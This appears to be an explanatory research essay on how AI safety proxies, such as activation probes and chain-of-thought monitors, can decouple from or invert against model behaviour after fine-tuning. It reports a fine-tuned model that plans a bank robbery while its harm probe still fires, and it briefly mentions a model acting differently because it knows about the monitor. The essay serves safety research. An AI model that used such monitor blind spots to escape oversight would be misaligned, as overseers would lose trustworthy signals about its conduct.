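# Why a safety proxy validated under one intervention can invert under another

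## What a safety proxy is and what it means to validate one

A safety proxy is a measurable quantity that developers use in place of something they want to know about an AI model but cannot observe directly, such as how often it deceives its users or helps with harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fitted a small classifier to the internal states of a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. They then trained the model on 1,600 ordinary instruction-and-answer examples. Before this training, the model refused to explain how to rob a bank. Afterward, it began to plan the robbery, although the unchanged classifier still classified the request as harmful. This leaves it unclear what a developer can conclude from the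 classifier's reading about how the model will behave.

The safety property is what the developer wants to know, and the classifier's reading is the proxy. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, defines a proxy as an observed score or signal that supports an inference about a broader target. It adds that nobody can show that a proxy and its target diverge by looking at the proxy alone. That takes an independent measurement of the target. If both measurements share the same prompts or the same judge, shared errors can make them agree. Social scientists call the underlying requirement construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) explains as having measures that represent what matters about the phenomenon.

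### Four kinds of proxy

A language model handles text in fragments called tokens, and for each token every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that turns such a list into a score. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, so score = w · h + b, where h is the list of activations, w the weights and b the constant. To fit a probe, researchers run the model on labelled requests, record h at a chosen layer and token, and use a standard statistical procedure to find the w and b that best separate the labels. Cao and colleagues used 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests for this and kept 288 of each for evaluation. They recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template, the fixed markers that software puts around a message to show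 where it ends and the model's reply begins.

Probes need little extra compute because, as *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) points out, they reuse activations the model already computes. They began as a research tool for finding what information a model's states contain, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes their move into active safety monitoring. Their original purpose still limits their use in monitoring, because a successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it when it answers.

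Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This written reasoning can also provide evidence about safety. The proxy is the verdict of a monitor, usually a second language model that reads the reasoning and flags problems, as *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses "monitorability" to mean whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that a model is taking dangerous actions. This differs from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the reasoning that produced the answer.

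Uncertainty scores come from the probabilities a model assigns to its own output. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compares a dozen of them. One is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. If the model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the average of their logarithms is about −0.34, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.71. Another is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Others measure how well the model's answers agree when it answers the same question several times. Developers use these scores to catch made-up facts or to decide which answers a person should check.

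Behavioural tests are the most familiar kind of safety proxy. A tester gives the model a set of prompts, a judge (a person or another model) labels each answer, and the labels are summarised as a rate, such as the share of harmful requests with which the model complied. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls this a proxy of a proxy, because the test's designers first reduce an abstract idea of safety to particular prompts and then reduce the answers to a number. The bank-robbery study treated the compliance rate as the safety property and checked the probe against it, whereas a study of behavioural tests would treat the same rate as the proxy and check it against something else.

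### The interventions

An intervention is any deliberate change to a model. Most interventions that matter here come after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They differ mainly in what the model learns from.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. For each example, the training raises the probability of the tokens in the given answer, and the model generates nothing of its own along the way. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses fixed pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, gives its formula, which is easier to read with one piece of shorthand. Let Δ(y) be the logarithm of the probability of answer y under the model in training, minus the same logarithm under a frozen reference copy.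 If training has doubled an answer's probability, Δ is log 2, or about 0.69. DPO then minimises

−log σ( β × (Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)) ),

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that the developer picks. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. It depends only on the gap, so it can fall even while both answers become less likely.

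In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and receives a reward for each. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the version that comes up most often below. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and training compares each answer's reward with the others in the group. If two of four answers earn 1 and two earn 0, training makes the first two more likely and the other two less likely. If all four earn the same reward, the comparison favors none of them.

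Reinforcement learning can change a model a lot, so developers often add a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty. In the shorthand above, the penalty is β times the average of Δ(y) over answers generated by the model being trained. GRPO originally included this term, though *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent work leaves it out. The penalty acts on output probabilities and does not directly limit the activations, which probes read.

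Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way to carry out these methods while training far fewer numbers. It freezes the model's original weights and trains small added matrices instead (*LoRA*, 2021). For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which has 16.8 million numbers, a rank-16 adapter adds two thin matrices with about 131,000 numbers in total. A developer can run SFT, DPO or GRPO either through LoRA or on all the weights, so two studies of "fine-tuning" may differ in this respect without readers paying it much attention.

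Data filtering happens before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for example, removed text on dual-use biology, the kind that could help someone make a weapon. Such a study compares models trained on different text, rather than one model before and after an intervention.

Edits to activations leave the weights unchanged. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes activation steering as adding a vector to the activations while the model runs, so that the remaining layers compute with the altered values. The vector is often the difference between the average activations of two groups of examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. Because a linear probe's score is a weighted sum of activations, with weights w, adding a vector d at the probe's layer changes the score by exactly w · d, whether or not the model's behaviour changes.

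### Scoring a proxy: AUROC

Most studies of probes summarise their accuracy as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one.

Suppose a deception probe scores five answers. The three deceptive answers score 9, 6 and 4, and the two honest ones score 5 and 1. Pairing each deceptive answer with each honest one gives six pairs, and the deceptive answer scores higher in all but one (4 against 5). The AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the deceptive answer scores higher, so here it is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking would give 1, and guessing gives 0.5 on average. A value below 0.5 means that honest answers usually score higher than deceptive ones.

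AUROC is calculated without choosing a cut-off, but a working monitor needs one to decide whether to flag an answer or let it pass. AUROC is also only as reliable as the labels used to calculate it. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) includes a proof that a detector can have an AUROC of 1 against stand-in labels and 0 against the behaviour those labels were supposed to represent.

### Validation across inputs and across interventions

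Researchers usually validate a probe by testing it on prompts that weren't used to fit it. Careful teams also test it on prompts from other sources, in other styles, or written to fool it. All of this is validation across inputs, meaning that the prompts vary while the model stays the same.

To validate a proxy across interventions, researchers read the proxy and independently measure the safety property in each changed model, then check whether the two still go together across many such models. Cao and colleagues did this with 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, recording how often each complied with harmful requests. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) covers a wider range of changes, twelve in all, including adapters and several ways of storing a model's numbers at lower precision, but it mainly measures whether a probe still detects what it was fitted to detect.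 A probe can pass that test and still predict the model's behavior poorly, as the robbery case shows.

A high score on the first kind of validation is not evidence about the second. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.99 over 10,000 new prompts, all run through the same weights, the result establishes very precisely how score and conduct are related in that one model. The next training run might preserve that relation. It might instead leave the activations as they were but change what the later layers do with them, so that the model starts to comply with requests that the probe still marks as harmful. The 10,000 results date from before the training, so they would be the same in either case and can't show which is more likely. Another million prompts run through the same weights would not help. The developer may well assume that the relation survives, and sometimes it does, but that is an assumption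 about the intervention, and the prompts provide no evidence for it.

The same reasoning applies from one intervention to another. All 138 models in Cao and colleagues' study came from supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show what happens under reinforcement learning.

A changed model can be tested with a frozen probe, which keeps its weights from before the intervention, or a refit probe, which is trained again on the changed model's activations for labelled examples. If the refit probe works, the information is still somewhere in the activations. Only the frozen probe tests whether the original reading can still be trusted, which is what matters to a developer who updates a model and leaves its monitor in place.

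### Threshold failure, decoupling and inversion

A proxy that worked before an intervention can go wrong after it in three ways. The table uses the five answers above and three invented sets of scores that the probe might give to comparable answers from a changed model. The monitor flags any score of 5.5 or more.

| | Deceptive answers | Honest answers | AUROC | Flagged at 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
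| Before the intervention | 9, 6, 4 | 5, 1 | 0.83 | two deceptive |
| Threshold failure | 5, 2, 0 | 1, −3 | 0.83 | none |
| Decoupling | 8, 5, 2 | 6, 3 | 0.50 | one deceptive, one honest |
| Inversion | 4, 2, 1 | 9, 3 | 0.17 | one honest |

In a threshold failure, the proxy ranks cases as well as before, but the old threshold misclassifies some of them. Here every score has dropped by 4, so the ranking is unchanged but the monitor flags nothing. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studies this failure in monitors with a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. A downward shift in scores makes such a monitor more permissive than intended, while an upward shift makes it flag harmless prompts that it used to pass. A check based on AUROC would miss a uniform shift in either direction.

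Decoupling means that the proxy no longer carries information about the safety property, so no choice of cut-off will help. A proxy can be decoupled from one property and still track another. In the robbery case, the probe still detects harmful requests very well, but it no longer indicates whether the model will refuse them, because its reading at the end of the request stays high either way.

A proxy inverts when it improves while the safety property gets worse, or the other way round. An inverted proxy is worse than no proxy, because a developer who uses it to choose between models will pick the more dangerous one.

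A proxy can also invert between models even when it ranks answers correctly within each one. Suppose a monitor flags 12% of a model's answers before training and 3% afterwards, while a separate audit finds that deceptive answers have risen from 10% to 25%. The flag rate has inverted as a measure of the model. The probe's scores may have reversed, as in the last row of the table, or they may have shifted down together, in which case a new threshold would repair the monitor. Finding out which happened requires labeling answers from the changed model and checking how the probe ranks them.

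## Why a correlation found under one intervention need not hold under another

When a proxy and a safety property rise and fall together, they are usually causally connected. The proxy may cause the property, the property may cause the proxy, or something else may cause both. Any of these can produce the same correlation across a set of models. The difference appears only when a developer changes a model, because whether both quantities move or only one depends on which variable the change acts on.

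### Cause, effect or shared cause

Suppose a model's early layers produce a signal when a request is harmful, and its later layers turn this signal into a refusal. A probe on the signal then measures a cause of refusal. Anything that weakens the signal will make refusals rarer, as long as the later layers use it as before. But training that alters the later layers can make refusals rarer without changing the signal. The robbery case in Cao and colleagues' study looks like this, since the probe still detected the harmful request after the model stopped refusing it.

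A monitor's flag rate is partly an effect of how deceptive a model's answers are, so training that makes the model less deceptive lowers the flag rate. But the flag rate also depends on wording, answer length and the monitor's cut-off, and changing any of these can lower it even if the model is just as deceptive as before.

A model trained on little text about a subject may hedge a lot and make many factual errors when it answers questions about that subject. Hedging then predicts errors without causing them, because both result from the lack of training text. More training text on the subject would reduce both, but training the model to sound confident would remove only the hedging.

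| Connection | Interventions that move both | Interventions that move only the proxy | Interventions that move only the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy causes the property | Changes to the proxy or its causes | None, while the link holds | Changes to the link or to the property's other causes |
| The property causes the proxy | Changes to the property or its causes | Changes to the link or to the proxy's other causes | None, while the link holds |
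| Something else causes both | Changes to the shared cause | Changes to the proxy's other causes | Changes to the property's other causes |

Breast cancer research has a well-studied example. Some patients receive drugs before surgery, and in some of them the tumour has disappeared by the time of the operation. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) report in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* that these patients relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Yet drugs that made tumours disappear more often did not predictably keep patients free of relapse for longer. This may be partly because patients with a low-risk cancer tend to do well on both measures whatever drug they get. Buyse and colleagues point out that analysts can adjust for recorded risk factors but not for unknown ones.

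Training usually acts at more than one point in such a diagram. One run may change how often a model deceives, how it words its answers and how its layers encode both, and the proxy reflects the combined effect of these changes.

### A worked example

Suppose a proxy's reading is P = H + E, where H is the amount of harmful conduct and E is how openly the model expresses it in whatever the proxy measures. The units are arbitrary, and real readings won't be simple sums. The original model has H = 0.5 and E = 0.6. Method A lowers H by 0.3 and doesn't change E. Method B raises H by 0.1 and lowers E by 0.5.

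| | Harmful conduct, H | Openness, E | Reading, P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| After method A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| After method B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Suppose the developer has carefully validated the proxy on many models trained with weaker and stronger versions of A. In all of them, P and H fell by equal amounts, so the developer infers from this perfect correlation that harm falls by as much as the reading. Under B the reading falls by 0.4, so the developer expects H to have dropped to 0.1, but it has risen to 0.6. If the developer chooses the method with the lower reading, it will pick B, at 0.7, over A, at 0.8, and get a model that does three times as much harm as the one it rejected.

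More data from method A would not have helped. A never changes E, so models trained with A contain no information about how changes in E affect the reading. A fall of 0.4 in P shows only that H and E together fell by 0.4. Harm has fallen only if E fell by less than 0.4, and the developer would have to measure E or H separately to find out.

If openness (E) fell by the same 0.5 in every answer, a new cut-off is enough to repair the monitor within the model that B produced. If E fell only in the harmful answers, their scores may now be lower than those of the harmless ones, and no cut-off will help. A family of methods that change E but not H is enough to decouple the reading from harm, because the reading then varies while harm stays the same.

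### Surrogate endpoints and Prentice's criterion

Medical statisticians have studied this problem for decades in surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that a clinical trial uses in place of the outcome that matters to patients, usually because that outcome takes years to observe. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) describes two drugs that US regulators approved based on surrogate endpoints. They first approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it lowered blood glucose, and two years later results showed that it also reduced cardiovascular deaths. They approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it reduced plaque in the brain, but later results showed no benefit to patients.

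Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test of a surrogate in 1989. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain it, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. The central requirement is that the surrogate captures everything the treatment does to the outcome. In symbols, with T for treatment, S for surrogate and Y for outcome,

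P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S).

Someone who knows a patient's surrogate value should learn nothing more about the patient's prospects from hearing which treatment the patient received.

Method A meets this requirement. H = P − 0.6 both before and after it, so the reading alone determines the harm. After method B, H = P − 0.1. A reading of 0.7 therefore corresponds to H = 0.1 after method A and H = 0.6 after method B, and nobody can infer the harm from the reading without knowing how the developer trained the model. Prentice's criterion applies to a surrogate paired with a particular treatment. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* makes the same point about medical markers, which may qualify as surrogates for one intervention and fail for others.

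The criterion also concerns groups, which can hide harm to individuals. Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, constructed an example in which Prentice's criterion holds, the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate, and a better surrogate worsens nobody's outcome. The treatment still harms 23.5% of people, although the average outcome improves by 3 percentage points because slightly more people gain than lose. A clinical trial can't measure the share harmed directly, since no patient goes through the trial both with and without the drug. AI developers, however, can run the original and the changed model on the same prompts and compare the answers one by one.

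### The surrogate paradox

In statistics, the surrogate paradox is an inversion in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) give three ways this can happen in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*. The treatment may do direct harm that outweighs its benefit through the surrogate. A hidden factor may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate in some patients while the outcome depends on the surrogate in others.

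The paradox does not require direct harm, though that is the easiest of these to imagine. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) repeats an invented example in which a heart drug affects survival only by changing the heartbeat. The patients fall into two groups that the doctors can't tell apart.

| | Group 1 (30% of patients) | Group 2 (70% of patients) |
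|---|---|---|
| Regular heartbeat without the drug | 98% | 2% |
| Regular heartbeat with the drug | 79% | 99% |
| Survival with an irregular heartbeat | 0% | 98% |
| Survival with a regular heartbeat | 98% | 99% |

The drug raises the share of patients with a regular heartbeat by 62 percentage points, and a regular heartbeat raises survival by 30 points on average. Yet the drug lowers survival from 97.4% to 92.5%. If there were no hidden groups, its effect on survival would be the product of these two effects, a gain of about 19 points. Survival falls because the drug corrects the heartbeat of people who would nearly all have lived anyway and disturbs the heartbeat of some of the people who can't survive without a regular one.

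A probe score averaged over thousands of prompts can mislead in the same way. Training might lower the score on many trivial lies and raise it on a few with serious consequences. The average would improve even though the model had become more dangerous.

Knowing that a better surrogate causes a better outcome is therefore not enough to rule out the paradox. Yin and colleagues show that the size of the effect also matters. For drugs that act only through the surrogate, they derive a threshold from the observed data. If the surrogate's effect on the outcome exceeds this threshold, the paradox is impossible. In the heartbeat example, the threshold is about 0.37 and the effect is only 0.30, so the paradox is not ruled out.

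### Three conditions that exclude it

A more general safeguard appears in the supplement to *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, by Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026). If higher values are better for both the surrogate and the outcome, the paradox can't occur when three conditions hold:

1. Within each group of patients, treated or untreated, those with a higher surrogate have better outcomes.
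2. The treatment raises the surrogate, or at least doesn't lower it.
3. At any given level of the surrogate, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

These conditions suffice because two steps turn the treated patients' average outcome into the untreated group's average. The first step replaces each treated patient's outcome with the average for untreated patients at the same surrogate level. By condition 3, this can't raise the average. The second step lowers the surrogate levels to those of the untreated group, which can't raise the average by conditions 1 and 2. The treated group must therefore have done at least as well as the untreated group on average.

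Lower is better for a reading of harm, so the directions of the conditions flip. Method B meets condition 1, since models with lower readings do less harm when openness is the same, and condition 2, since it lowers the reading. It breaks condition 3 because, at a reading of 0.7, a model trained with B has H = 0.6, while one trained with A or left alone would have H = 0.1. Condition 3 requires only that the treatment do no harm at each level of the surrogate. Prentice's criterion is stricter and requires equality at each level, so B fails it too.

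The heart drug also breaks condition 3, even though it has no side effects. Among untreated patients with an irregular heartbeat, 97% survive, because nearly all of them belong to the group that tolerates an irregular heartbeat. Among treated patients with one, fewer than 10% survive, because most of them belong to the group that doesn't tolerate it. The drug changes which patients have an irregular heartbeat, and therefore how likely a patient with one is to survive. Fine-tuning could likewise change which kinds of answer receive a given probe score, even if it did nothing else to make those answers more harmful.

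Condition 3 is also the hardest to check, because it concerns outcomes under the new treatment, which surrogates are meant to avoid measuring. Hsiao and colleagues observe that researchers can test the conditions only in the earlier study, where they recorded both surrogate and outcome. Applying the result to a new study means assuming that the relation between surrogate and outcome has stayed the same. They add that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a violation doesn't prove that the treatment is harmful. With several completed trials, statisticians can pool the data to estimate the risk of a paradox in the next one, as Hsiao and Parast (2026) do in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*.

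A proxy can lose its value because people act on it, even when it lies on the causal path and nothing else interferes. Buyse and colleagues consider this arguably the most important reason why surrogates disappoint in cancer trials. Doctors may give stronger treatment after surgery to patients whose tumours have not disappeared. If that treatment works, patients on a drug with a poor response rate can survive as long as patients on a drug with a good one. Similarly, if an AI developer gives extra safety training to every model with a bad early reading, the early readings can stop predicting how the finished models behave.

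### Two trials in which the surrogate improved and more patients died

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These beats predict sudden death, and doctors had drugs that suppressed them. The *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, said that nobody knew whether the drugs also reduced the risk of death. The trial made sure that the surrogate, fewer extra beats, improved by first trying the drugs on patients and then randomly assigning a drug or a placebo only to those whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed.

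The investigators stopped the part of the trial that tested flecainide and encainide because too many patients on the drugs were dying. According to NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients (8.3%) on one of the two drugs died over an average of 10 months, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo. Disturbances of heart rhythm caused two-thirds of the deaths, although the drugs had suppressed the extra beats that were supposed to predict them. We can tell from the death counts that condition 3 or one of the others failed, but not how. The drugs may have provoked fatal rhythms directly, and the extra beats may partly have been a sign of a damaged heart rather than a cause of death.

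The second case is closer to the problem of moving from one training method to another, because cholesterol had a good record as a surrogate. Statins lower LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls, and large trials had shown that they also reduce heart attacks and deaths. Torcetrapib lowered LDL and raised HDL ("good") cholesterol by a different mechanism, blocking a protein called CETP that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood.

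Pfizer tested torcetrapib in the ILLUMINATE trial, which assigned 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease to the statin atorvastatin, either alone or with torcetrapib. In its review on 1 December 2006, the trial's safety board counted 82 deaths among people taking torcetrapib and 51 among the others, as the trade publication Pink Sheet (2006) reported. Pfizer abandoned the drug. Brody, Sitlani and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*, report that in the full analysis torcetrapib raised the death rate by 58%, the rate of cardiovascular events by 25%, and systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mmHg. Statins resemble method A, which changes the reading and the outcome together, and torcetrapib resembles method B.

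Researchers still disagree about why the patients died. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) calls the cause unknown. It notes that patients with larger rises in blood pressure had lower mortality than those with smaller ones, which is evidence against blood pressure as the explanation. It lists the hormone aldosterone and the blocking of CETP itself as other candidates. A more recent review, *Beyond Body Weight*, instead attributes the deaths to effects unrelated to CETP, including higher aldosterone and blood pressure.

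Evidence from a related drug supports part of that view. In *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*, Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues tested another CETP blocker, evacetrapib, against placebo. After a median of 26 months, 12.9% of patients on the drug and 12.8% on placebo had suffered a cardiovascular event. Blocking CETP therefore doesn't seem to be harmful in itself, which suggests that torcetrapib's harm came from something peculiar to that drug. But evacetrapib also improved patients' cholesterol readings without reducing cardiovascular events, so a toxic side effect can't be the whole explanation. Torcetrapib's additional harm would have been enough to turn this decoupling of the surrogate from the outcome into an inversion.

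### A perfect AUROC against the wrong label

In a validation study, the labels can be surrogates as well as the score. Researchers testing whether a probe detects harmful answers need labelled answers, and the labels often record something easier to see than harm, such as whether an answer contains openly harmful wording. The table shows four answers from a model before an intervention and four from the same model afterwards. The probe's scores and the wording labels are the same both times.

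| Probe score | Openly harmful wording | Does harm, before | Does harm, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 1 | no | no | yes |

Every answer with harmful wording scores higher than every answer without it, both before and after the intervention, so the AUROC against the wording label stays at 1. The AUROC against actual harm is also 1 before the intervention, but it falls to 0 afterwards because every harmful answer then scores lower than every harmless one. A researcher who repeated the validation on the changed model using the wording label would get a perfect AUROC again and miss the reversal.

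The proof in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* covers the values in between. Let the score be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the stand-in label be "yes" whenever the score is above one half. The AUROC against that label is 1. Now let the true label agree with the stand-in for a share a of cases, chosen without regard to the score, and let it be the opposite for the rest. A truly positive case then has a score in the upper half with probability a, and a truly negative one with probability 1 − a. The positive case wins for certain when it is in the upper half and the negative one in the lower half, which has probability a². When both are in the same half, which has probability 2a(1 − a), it wins half the time. The AUROC against the truth is therefore

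a² + a(1 − a) = a.

An agreement of 90% gives an AUROC of 0.9, and complete disagreement gives 0.

When a behaviour is rare, a stand-in label can agree with the truth on nearly every answer and still be unsafe to use. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, the stand-in marks only the one with the highest score, while the only harmful answer has the lowest score. The two labels agree on 98 answers, but the score's AUROC is 1 against the stand-in and 0 against the truth. Most of the behaviours that worry safety researchers are rare, so high agreement between a stand-in label and a careful one is weak evidence that the stand-in is safe to use, unless they also agree among the positive cases.

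A result against a stand-in label can still carry over. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* also bounds the gap between the two AUROC values, which must be small if the scores of positive cases have nearly the same distribution under both labels and the scores of negative cases do too. Checking this requires both labels for answers from the same model, which after an intervention means the changed model.

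### Goodhart's law, and why inversion doesn't need it

Many people in AI safety would call all of these failures examples of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split the law into four variants in 2018, and the example with H and E can illustrate each one.

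The regressional variant arises from selection. Suppose a developer tries many training methods, each of which changes H and E by independent random amounts of similar size, and keeps the one with the lowest reading. On average, only half of its fall in P will come from H, so harm falls, but by less than the reading does. In the extremal variant, the relation holds over the ordinary range but fails at the extremes. Readings between 0.8 and 1.1 might reflect harm quite well, while a reading near zero might occur only in models that have stopped expressing anything openly. The adversarial variant involves another agent with its own goals, such as a model that behaves differently because it has information about the monitor.

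The causal variant matters most here. A proxy can correlate with a goal without causing it, and intervening on the proxy may then do nothing for the goal. Lowering E to reduce P is an example. Doctors run the same risk when they suppress extra heartbeats hoping to prevent sudden death, as did Pfizer when it developed torcetrapib to change cholesterol levels. Training a model directly on a probe's score is also a deliberate intervention on a proxy.

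But the inversion happens whether or not anyone aims at P, because method B acts on E more strongly than on H, and in the opposite direction. If the developer had used B to make answers shorter or more polite, and had looked at the probe only after training, the reading would still have fallen by 0.4 and harm would still have risen by 0.1.

An inversion can happen by accident, without any optimization against the proxy. Suppose a training method changes H and E by independent random amounts, each drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, and that nobody selects methods by their readings. If the two changes are typically the same size, P and H move in opposite directions in a quarter of cases. If changes in openness are typically three times as large as changes in harm, the share rises to about 40%. If they are a third as large, it falls to about 10%. Real training methods don't change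 H and E at random, so these figures aren't estimates for actual models. But because accidental inversions are possible, a developer who has kept a probe out of training altogether still has to ask what else the training changed.

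## How ordinary fine-tuning changes what a probe's reading means

Developers fine-tune chat models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as improving how they answer customers or write code. This training doesn't use the probe's score (a later section covers training that does), so any change in what the score means is a side effect.

Cao and colleagues, whose study supplied the robbery case, provide the most detailed evidence. They fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets: three of general instructions with answers (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca), one of school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and one of medical exam questions (MedQA). Most runs used LoRA, but 18 trained all the weights. A judge model then labelled each fine-tuned model's answers to 288 harmful requests. The researchers counted refusal as weakened if the model's compliance rate had risen by at least 10 percentage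 points.

Refusal weakened in 84 of the 138 models. In the LoRA runs on seven of the models, training on Alpaca always weakened refusal and raised compliance by a median of 22 points. The mathematics and medical data changed compliance by only a few points, except in OLMo-2-13B, where the mathematics problems raised it by 23 to 35 points. The topic of the training data therefore doesn't reliably predict whether fine-tuning will weaken refusal.

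### Recognising harm and refusing it

Cao and colleagues read each model's activations at two positions. The first is the last token of the request, where the model has processed everything the user wrote. The second is the last token of the chat template, a few tokens later, where the model computes the first word of its answer. They build on earlier research on chat models, which found that activations at the first position mainly reflect whether the request is harmful, while those at the second mainly reflect whether the model will refuse it.

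They checked this with harmless prompts written to sound dangerous, which chat models often refuse by mistake. In the original models, the template probe flagged 47% to 83% of these prompts, while the request probe flagged only 1% to 6%. The template probe therefore seems to be more a measure of the model's tendency to refuse. The request probe tracks the content of the request more closely, but at its usual cut-off it missed 49% to 73% of harmful requests from sources not used to fit it.

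On requests from the familiar sources, both probes were almost perfect in the original models, so AUROC was too insensitive to show gradual changes. The researchers therefore also used the separation d′, which is the difference between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests divided by the standard deviation of scores within the two groups. A probe's retention is its d′ in the fine-tuned model divided by its d′ in the original one, so a retention of 1 means that it separates the groups as well as it did before fine-tuning.

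Suppose harmless requests score −4 on average and harmful ones 4, with a spread of 1 in each group and a cut-off of 0. Then d′ is 8. After fine-tuning, the harmless requests still average −4, but the harmful ones average 0.3 and the spread is 1.3. Now d′ is 4.3/1.3, or about 3.3, and retention is 0.41. If the scores follow bell curves,

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The AUROC falls only from 1.00 to 0.99, but 41% of the harmful requests now score below the cut-off.

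These invented numbers resemble the results at the template's last token. The table gives the median retention for models whose refusal held and for those whose refusal weakened.

| | Request, refusal held | Request, refusal weakened | Template, refusal held | Template, refusal weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen harmfulness probe | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Refit harmfulness probe | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
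| Frozen probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

When applied at the request, the frozen harmfulness probe had an AUROC of at least 0.9987 in every model, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. How well the probe still separated harmful from harmless requests there was almost unrelated to the rise in compliance (a rank correlation of 0.16). At the template, the correlation was −0.87, so models whose compliance had risen more tended to keep less separation. Where refusal had weakened, the template probe at its old cut-off missed a median of 39% of the harmful requests, but it never flagged a harmless one, and its AUROC never fell below 0.981.

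Some loss at the template is unsurprising, because training on answers changes how a model begins them. Cao and colleagues estimated this general effect with a control probe for whether a request is longer than usual, a property unrelated to harm. The control also lost separation at the template, somewhat more where refusal had weakened, but the harmfulness probe followed refusal much more closely. In all eight models, every fine-tune that weakened refusal had lower harmfulness retention than every fine-tune that didn't. The length probe showed this pattern in only two models.

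Refitting the probe recovers part of the loss, from 0.38 to 0.67. Fine-tuning therefore caused the loss partly by rearranging the information, which a new probe can pick up, and partly by reducing the separation itself.

The pattern also holds among requests to the same model. On a scale where the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1, harmful requests had a median of 0.39 at the template when weakened models complied and 0.62 when they refused. At the request's last token, the requests they complied with were still at 0.95. After one Llama model was trained on Alpaca, a request for tools that collect email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01 at the template, and the model supplied a list. A low score makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A question about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home fell from 0.97 to 0.30, and the model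 still declined to help.

These results don't show that the change at the template causes the loss of refusal. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention had dropped to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, when compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. That order is consistent with the template change causing the loss, but also with a gradual change throughout the later layers that shows up in a continuous score before it is large enough to change the model's answers.

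### What an auditor would conclude from one position

An auditor who read only the request position would find nothing wrong with any of the 138 models. All of them still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. But the reading is decoupled from whether a model refuses, because it stays the same whether the model complies with 1% of harmful requests or with 90%.

The request probe can still be useful to a developer who uses it to block harmful requests without relying on the model to refuse them, because this use depends only on recognizing such requests. Even then, the developer should test the probe on requests from other sources, where its median retention was 0.84 in the models with weakened refusal.

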